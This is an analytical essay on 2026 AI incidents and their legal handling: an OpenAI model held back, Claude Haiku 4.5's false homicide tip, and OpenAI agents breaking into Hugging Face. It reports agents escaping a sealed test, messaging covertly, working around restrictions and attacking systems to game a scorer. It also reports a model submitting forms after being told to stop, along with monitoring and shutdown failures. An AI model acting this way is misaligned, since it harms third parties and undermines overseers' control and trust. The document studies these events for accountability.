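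OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever customers let it use tools, and can halt a task automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol was. The company still judged the remaining risk low enough for release, partly because Astra respected restrictions better than Sol in its own tests. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the UK institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out certain unauthorised attacks.

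### How fast OpenAI can stop its own model

Because Astra is a hosted model, OpenAI needs time to notice a problem and decide to act, but not to reach the machines. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying in its research systems. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

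A real case on 20 September took longer. A model in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. By November OpenAI had a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). That is impressive, but the September delay lasted hours, and a faster mechanism doesn't help while people are still deciding whether to use it.

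Drills could show how long the decision takes. In the 2025 version of its framework, however, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and focused on continuously testing individual safeguards. The change may have improved the safeguards, but it leaves outsiders without a regular measurement of decision time, which matters most once prevention has failed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI called off

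On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that a model is more useful if it persists when a task becomes difficult, and that GPT-6.1 was better at this than earlier models, but that the same persistence can lead it to exceed what the user allowed.

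OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest capability threshold and held back another because of how it behaved. Its framework lets it release a model above a threshold if it judges its safeguards good enough. One of those safeguards is the model's own tendency to follow instructions and respect limits. If that tendency is too weak, OpenAI has less reason to think a dangerous model is safe to release.

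OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is decent evidence that its internal reviews can stop one. But it had published no score that GPT-6.1 failed to reach, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision, or objected if it had gone the other way. Later versions may be easier to judge. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers write a structured safety argument before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration for now.

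GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI said the public version has stricter limits than the one AISI tested and that customers must pass a separate check to use its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

### Could anyone else enforce the line?

Other developers have made similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists features that company policies share, including conditions for halting development and provisions for oversight and policy updates. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are meant to prompt safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI modelled its paperwork partly on Anthropic's, with one report on what a model can do and another on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

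Such frameworks compare poorly with risk management in other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. Most companies had set no numerical limit on the risk they were willing to accept.

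Part of the problem is that the framework's wording is vague. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, which developers often call meaningful uplift. Suppose that amateurs complete five of ten laboratory steps without the model and six with it. One reviewer could call the extra step meaningful and another could call it noise, and the framework has no criterion for deciding between them. "Reasonably hardened" and "sufficiently minimize" have the same weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 piece in the newsletter ailabwatch, criticized OpenAI for saying little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and argued that the document therefore isn't much of a commitment. It also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, a response the company would need sixteen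 months later.

A vaguely worded rule can still be enforced. Courts decide every day what "reasonable care" means, and they can do so because they are independent of the parties, hear evidence from both sides and build up precedents. With a company threshold, the party that must obey the rule also interprets it. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually open disclosure, including facts against its own interest, but objects that the company wrote the Critical threshold and assessed its own model against it. This objection seems to me more serious than the vagueness, and more precise definitions would only partly answer it.

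### The case for flexible thresholds

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping some flexibility. A precise line can go out of date within months, as Astra's 100% benchmark score and AISI's failed prediction suggest. If OpenAI had tied Critical to a benchmark score in April 2025, it would probably have chosen the wrong one. Flexibility also lets a company act early. On 7 August OpenAI had no proof that Astra was Critical, and a rule that required proof would have let work continue unchanged until September.

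Strict limits also hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra's cyber functions would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A regulator with a fixed rule might find it hard to make exceptions for hospitals or power companies.

These are good arguments for letting somebody adjust the line, but they don't show that the developer should do it. AISI also revised its tests in response to new models, and it has no product to launch. The company knows more about its models than any outsider does, but a duty to share test results would reduce that advantage.

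OpenAI can also move the line itself. Its 2025 revision of the framework removed political persuasion from the tracked dangers and left it to other company policies. The company is now rewriting the framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI's recent changes mostly add safeguards, but no outside body has to approve it.

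If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. To use it, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. The clause has some logic, because one company's safeguards do less good when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI again judges for itself whether the conditions are met, and it may have to do so soon. Haigh expects open-weight models to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they are 4 to 6 months behind the frontier.

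## A shopping bot seized in 2015 and a false tip in 2026: what police can do and whom the law can punish

A company threshold applies before any harm occurs, while police and prosecutors usually act afterwards, under laws written for people. In 1982 police confiscated a robot, considered citing its owner for advertising without a permit, and gave it back, as the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch recount in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Two later cases, one Swiss and one American, were also minor, but in both the software did something for which police could have arrested a person.

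### The Random Darknet Shopper

In late 2014 the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, gave a program $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on a darknet market, a hidden online marketplace with a large trade in illegal goods. The program, called the Random Darknet Shopper, bought random items and had them sent to a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland, which displayed them. *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (Gorton, 2015) lists counterfeit clothing, untaxed cigarettes and a set of fire-brigade master keys among the purchases. The bot also bought a scan of a fake Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy tablets.

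Swiss police learned of the exhibition from social media, according to Abbott and Sarch. On 12 January 2015, the day after it closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the bot and everything it had bought. Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015) reports that the stated purpose was to protect other people from the drugs by destroying them.

The authorities treated the bot as an object and considered charging only its makers. According to Vice, Weisskopf and Smoljo believed for three months that they would be charged with drug possession, although Gorton writes that they never seriously feared prison. The prosecutor dropped the case in April on the grounds that possessing the ecstasy had been a reasonable way to start a public debate, and that the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the drugs. The artists got back the bot and all its purchases except the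 ecstasy, which the authorities had tested and destroyed. Someone who ran a similar bot for convenience rather than art could not count on the same leniency.

Most of the seven steps from act to confirmed stop were easy in this case because the evidence was on public display, the owners had identified themselves, and the authorities could carry the whole system out of the building. But the authorities arrived too late to prevent any of the purchases.

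### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a page about one homicide, the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named there. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the full text, which ends with a request for the police to get in touch. But the page described no suspect, and the model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

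The police department's spam filter caught the message, so investigators never saw it. Nobody at Anthropic noticed it at first either. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* says the company had begun reviewing records of its tests in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, stopped the test, and told the police on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* says Anthropic told them on 8 October, after completing technical checks.

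The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They accepted that their own safeguards had limited the damage, but considered it serious that an AI system had posed as a person with knowledge of a homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and several other incidents as minimal. The company has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

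According to the police's dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. On 9 October the Trump administration said that it now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. That requirement could shorten the delay in reporting but not the delay in finding the tip, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic had the record of the tip all along, but to find it sooner, it would have had to check its tests routinely, without waiting for a rival's accident to prompt a review.

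### Why the tip was probably not a crime

Most crimes require a prohibited act and a guilty mind. Depending on the offence, a guilty mind can mean that the accused intended the harm, knew what they were doing, or disregarded an obvious risk. Pennsylvania's law on false reports, in the January 2025 version published by FindLaw, makes it a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. A more serious offence requires intent to implicate somebody else. The tip accused nobody, so the lesser offence is the closer match, and it would fit almost exactly if a human had written the same words.

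But the offence requires "a person", and an AI system is not a legal person. It can't own property, answer a lawsuit or stand trial. As a company, Anthropic is a legal person, and it was clearly responsible for the test because it was the developer, operator and user. A prosecutor would still have to show that somebody there knew about the false tip when the model sent it, and apparently nobody did.

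Suppose a court could consider what the model itself knew. Anthropic believes, based on the transcript, that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but the company said in its report that further analysis might change this view. Jurors infer what a human suspect knew from the suspect's behaviour, assuming that the suspect's mind works much like their own. They have no comparable basis for judging a language model. They would also depend heavily on Anthropic's records and its explanation of them, although the company has an interest in the answer.

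### Users, developers, operators and companies

The law can readily punish a user who deliberately uses an AI system to commit a crime. In *When Thinking Machines Break the Law*, Schneier compares the machine in such a case to a gun or a lockpick, a tool controlled by its user. The user has the criminal intent, as does a developer who writes a program in order to steal.

The case against the Swiss artists is less obvious. They didn't choose the ecstasy, but they sent a bot to buy at random in a market known for drugs, then kept and exhibited the tablets. A possession charge would have rested on what they did after the package arrived, however little control they had over the purchase. Abbott and Sarch add that, under US law, prosecutors could also have charged whoever supplied the bitcoin and hosted the exhibition with aiding the offence.

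Abbott and Sarch imagine a "Random Shopper" that buys necessities for college dormitories. Its developers initially restrict it to Amazon, but it learns from users that other sites are cheaper and that some people define necessities more broadly. It eventually buys ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. If volunteers around the world wrote the software, it may be unclear who counts as a developer, and there may be no owner or user to prosecute instead.

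When nobody intended the harm, prosecutors are likely to look at the operator. They can rely on recklessness or criminal negligence for some offences, especially those involving death or injury, but not for a false report, which requires knowledge. Whether an operator was careless also depends on what it could have expected. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. That omission may have seemed understandable in July, but each published incident makes it a little harder for an operator who repeats it to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

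A company can be guilty of a crime, and so can its staff. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, US courts can attribute an employee's guilty mind to the company if the employee commits an offence in the course of work. The doctrine is awkward to extend to AI agents because it assumes that the employee has a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch note that companies can also face charges when defective procedures cause harm that is hard to trace to any one person's wrongdoing. This is closer to what happened at Anthropic, although a prosecutor would still need an offence that fits.

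Civil law is easier to use. A claimant usually has to show only that the defendant was careless and that this caused a loss, and for some dangerous activities the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Pulse of NH, and California filed its own suit in November. Philadelphia's police are working with the city's law department, according to Fox 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. But damages normally depend on the size of the loss, and a message in a spam folder costs a city very little. The prospect of damages therefore gives a company only a weak reason to prevent near misses, even when the same mistake could have sent detectives after an innocent man.

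### Punishing the AI system itself

Some legal scholars would fill the gap by convicting the AI system itself. Gabriel Hallevy argues that courts should be able to hold an AI system criminally liable if it meets every element of an offence, since they already do this with companies. Ying Hu defends a narrower version, limited to robots that make non-trivial moral decisions, can communicate those decisions to people, and are permitted to act without immediate supervision.

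Abbott and Sarch examine the idea of punishing an AI system where it is most attractive, in what they call Hard AI Crimes. In these cases, a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally culpable, either because nobody acted culpably or because nobody can practicably trace the system's behaviour to those who did. They then ask whether punishment would do any good, whether it would be unfair, and whether something less drastic would work as well.

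They think punishment could deter future harm and express society's condemnation of what happened. The deterrence would presumably work through people. The threat of deactivation wouldn't deter a program that has no preference about whether it keeps running, but its owner would lose a valuable product and might take more care with the next one.

The obvious objection is that a program can't be guilty, so punishing it makes as much sense as hitting a computer that has crashed. Abbott and Sarch offer three answers, which vary in strength:

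- A court could attribute a person's guilty mind to the AI system, as it does with a company. This is least useful in a Hard AI Crime, where there may be no culpable person to borrow from.
- Legislators could use strict liability, which requires no guilty mind. They already do so for some offences, but mostly for regulatory ones such as selling contaminated food, and many people would hesitate to extend it to serious crimes.
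- Courts could develop tests for the equivalent of intention or knowledge in the system itself. The Philadelphia transcript suggests how hard these would be to apply, since even the developer described its reading as provisional.

Another objection is that punishment would also hurt innocent people. Fining a company hurts shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong, and courts accept this, so Abbott and Sarch don't treat the objection as decisive. With AI the effect could be much larger. Many separate copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 can run at once from identical weights, and the copy that produced the tip stopped running long before anyone knew about it. There is no longer a copy to deactivate, and deactivating the whole model would punish every customer who uses it.

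Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that it doesn't justify doing so. Punishment would require radical legal changes, confuse basic concepts and risk what they call rights creep, in which systems that bear criminal liability gradually acquire legal rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with broader civil liability. One such change might make it an offence to let an agent act on live websites without promptly reviewing what it did there, which would have been relevant to Anthropic's 72 days.

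That conclusion is convincing as long as there is someone to punish. If the deterrent works through owners anyway, it is simpler to threaten them directly. But Schneier notes that deterrence fails when no punishment makes sense. This applies to a program without an owner, assets or any fear of being switched off. Neither convicting it nor amending the law on negligence would change how it behaves.

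### Agents that obey the law by design

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, tries to prevent the offence. It proposes that legislators impose legal duties directly on AI agents, and that companies be required to design agents that refuse to breach those duties even when users tell them to. The agents would be "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights, so they wouldn't have to be legal persons. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes, search case law and ask a lawyer about hard cases.

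"Law-Following AI" warns that making owners liable could still leave a market for what it calls AI henchmen. A henchman is loyal to its owner and breaks the law whenever the benefit to the owner outweighs the risk. Liability restrains it only where detection is likely, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. Human employees often have some respect for the law and may refuse an illegal order even if they would get away with it. A government that replaced its staff with henchmen would lose that protection, and lawsuits might not make up for it, because immunity rules often shield the state and its officials.

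For this reason the article makes its strongest claims about government and other high-stakes work, where an organisation might have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. The agents would not have to obey every minor rule. Criminal law, constitutional law and basic rules on civil wrongs matter most. When the law is unclear, an agent could sometimes take a step that might turn out to be illegal, as a careful person does.

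A law-following agent in place of the Random Darknet Shopper would not have bought the ecstasy. It's less certain that the proposal would have prevented the Philadelphia tip. If Anthropic is right that the model was only producing an example, then the tip was a mistake, and a law-following agent can still break the law by mistake. In a different test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it predicted another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal.

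A competing view is that better enforcement against owners would be enough. The police will have AI too, and could use it to detect offences, probe an agent's behaviour and work out its goals. They might find agents easier to investigate than people, since agents could have fewer rights and developers could make them more transparent. Owners who thought they would probably be caught would have good reason to buy law-abiding agents, even without a separate rule about design.

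This argument assumes that agents reliably do what their owners want, which is not what happened in Philadelphia. It also assumes that society can absorb the first offence. Constant monitoring might catch an agent earlier, but staff could struggle to keep up, and it would remove much of the independence that makes agents useful. For ordinary fraud or theft, better enforcement may well be enough. The case for building legal limits into agents is stronger where the harm is irreversible or the owner is the state. O'Keefe et al. present their proposal as a complement to liability. Neither approach does much about a person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and is good at hiding.

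### Stopping a system without convicting anyone

In March 2018 Trent Teyema, a senior cyber official at the FBI, answered a question about who is responsible when a program commits a crime. Teyema said the FBI would go after the person who wrote it, and that cases in which that person meant no harm might raise questions of civil or criminal negligence. Teyema was also concerned about malicious code that gets loose and has wider effects. Nextgov's *Would the FBI Arrest Tony Stark or Ultron?* reports that Teyema told the audience that, for such code, "it's not about how we arrest it but how do we stop it". The FBI would seize the code in either case.

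Holding someone responsible can take years, because a court has to establish who did what and what they knew. Stopping a system is urgent and doesn't require proving anyone guilty. The St. Gallen prosecutors seized the bot and destroyed the drugs but charged nobody. A conviction also doesn't stop a program if copies are still running on other machines.

The two tasks are still legally connected, because police generally need legal grounds to search a building or take a computer, and the usual ground is suspicion of a crime. In St. Gallen they had that ground regardless of what the artists had intended, because the tablets themselves were illegal. The false tip left no illegal object, so if nobody had the knowledge that the offence requires, police might have struggled to justify a warrant to seize the machines. When nobody is criminally liable, police may therefore also lack the power to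 intervene, unless legislators provide a separate power to stop a dangerous system whether or not anyone has committed an offence.

Seizing one computer worked in St. Gallen, but stopping a program spread over several countries might require remote police operations. The Philadelphia police needed neither, because Anthropic found the tip, traced it to its own model and ended the test. If the tip had come from an open-weight model on a stranger's server, the anonymous message would probably still be in the police spam folder, and the police would probably not know that an AI system had written it.

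## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: how long it took to notice, stop and explain

A week before the Philadelphia tip, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and spent about two and a half days inside the systems that run its live service. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could carry out cyberattacks: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model OpenAI didn't intend to release. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability.

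According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and data that other developers download.

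Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried it out at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them separate, but about 1,200 made contact and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model. The agents worked around OpenAI's restrictions. Some records of what they did are unreliable.

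Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the investigators inferred a motive from the agents' recorded reasoning. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck with such a task looked for another way to pass, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's report describes them as trying to find the solutions online. METR's explanation seems better supported, because many of the agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution to steal.

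### Eight weeks from the first warning to the explanation

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training begin to leave messages for one another on an internal server |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet use |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
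| 5 July | After the server crashes, staff discover that agents have taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
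| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face noticed the intruders and locked them out within two and a half days. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible, or more than three weeks counting from the alert of 27 June.

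OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the right test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but the people on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. Staff responded more strongly on 5 July, taking the server offline, cancelling the agents' access and telling the software's maker about the flaw. However, the leaders of incident response did not realise how significant the messages were, and the cyber tests restarted two days later.

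OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The staff had some excuse, because models often cheat on tests and signs of hacking were easy to mistake for normal activity during a test of hacking.

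### Which of the seven steps held

Hugging Face noticed the break-in because the language models it uses to sort through its security data flagged a suspicious pattern. The agents still had a whole weekend in its network. The company has since improved its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. A small business without such a system might not have noticed the agents at all.

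Tracing the attack was the weakest step. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model the system used, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. It used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Open weights therefore helped the investigation, though they also make a dangerous system harder to stop.

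OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch as early as 17 July, but only because OpenAI was a customer and wanted to know whether its own data had leaked. OpenAI's connection to the attack emerged three days later. Agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July and set off an alarm. Staff who investigated the alarm found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, which might eventually have led it to the same answer. OpenAI found the connection partly by luck, because the activity that set off the alarm had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

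Nobody then had to search further for the operator, because OpenAI came forward the next day. It had built the models, was running them and had set the task. A criminal who had rented computers under a false name would have kept quiet.

The case did not test anyone's legal power to stop a system, because Hugging Face was defending its own network and OpenAI was switching off its own test. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At that point the FBI could hardly have ordered anyone to stop the system, because nobody had identified it. It is also unclear what power the FBI could have used if OpenAI had refused to act. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress days after OpenAI's announcement, would let the government order a shutdown.

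Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access to its network, which kept the agents out but didn't shut them down. Many had already stopped by then, and the attack was fading. According to Hugging Face's later reconstruction, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but doesn't know why. The attack might have lasted longer if they had kept running.

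Stopping the models was comparatively easy because they ran on OpenAI's own computers. Nobody had to search for the machines or ask a foreign government for help. Even so, the shutdown took days. OpenAI halted the active ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family, and two days later the company stopped all training and inference with the model and its derivatives. The version found on 29 July appears to have been overlooked because it was so little used. An unannounced shutdown drill, like the one the termination principle would call for, ought to find such a copy. If a company can lose track of a model in its own data centres, outside authorities are unlikely to do better at finding copies on machines they have never seen.

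### Evidence, and who gets to see it

OpenAI saved the contents of the compromised server before rebuilding it, copied the agents' messages and moved the affected models into restricted storage. This evidence only helps if somebody independent can use it.

Complete records show what a system did and in what order. They may not show why staff let a test continue after an alert, so an investigator also has to interview the people involved. The investigator must also be able to rerun the model many times under similar conditions, to find out whether the behaviour was a freak event or something the model does regularly. If a model does something in one run out of a thousand, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Rerunning the model is also the most direct way to check whether a fix works.

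In late July, The Decoder reports, METR asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. It wants these researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could learn more by removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

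METR's own investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. Its three researchers spent six days on the premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credit. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had encrypted it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Encrypting the model was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it meant that no outsider could test whether the model would do the same again. Letting approved investigators run the model on a sealed computer might have met both needs.

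OpenAI also defined the period under review. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the investigators could look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. The break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July was also out of scope. As a result, METR did not examine the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, from which other companies could probably learn the most.

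There were two further reasons for caution. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the cuts it points out. The researchers also admit that some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction were affected by the concern that other companies might stop inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but a public investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't face that pressure.

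Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed one. Future investigators could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, as Hugging Face did.

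Despite these limits, the investigators estimate they saw just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the week of the attack, so their figures for the scale of the incident are fairly reliable. Their account of the motive is more tentative because it depends on the agents' written reasoning and another model's summaries of it.

### What OpenAI changed

In its report, OpenAI describes stronger barriers around risky tests, with two separate layers of network isolation so that a single failure doesn't open a route to the internet. It has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning, which used to focus on internal coding work, to the training and testing of frontier models. The same plan includes the 30-minute target for alerts that OpenAI adopted in August.

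Other measures deal with the decision to stop. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every test of a given type at once, and a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. It is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or notify outsiders.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, though METR's investigation did not assess it. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and staff decided not to act on it, so the new escalation rules may matter more than faster alerts. Those rules don't seem to have solved the problem by September, when OpenAI was again slow to act on an alarm, this time about a model that had reached a public chatbot.

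### Subpoenas and California's suit

Public authorities became heavily involved only after the agents had stopped. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of states demanded more transparency from OpenAI in August, arguing that the company's failure to keep its products safe posed an imminent risk to their residents. Alabama, a member of the coalition, issued a subpoena later that month, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

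The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to subpoena other organisations later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC is investigating possible violations of US consumer protection law, which it enforces. It may establish whether the companies described their safeguards honestly, but that would not by itself give anyone the power to switch off a model.

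California has gone further and sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The complaint concentrates on the company's own conduct and leaves aside whether an AI system can commit a crime. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It argues that this violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

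The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society. This claim looks harder to prove, because the July attack mainly hurt one company. The state therefore points to a wider pattern, including access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

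Much of the argument will be about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in. California calls it "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events of 27 June and 5 July support California, because by then OpenAI knew that agents in the same test were communicating and had taken over a server. In OpenAI's favour, it repaired the server after the second alert, and the agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw.

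OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The first point is largely true. In May, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, drawing on information from four major developers. But this may not help OpenAI in court, because a problem the whole industry knew about is easier to foresee.

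The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. California says its subpoenas produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. If California's description is accurate, three invited researchers saw far more of the evidence than the state obtained through its subpoenas.

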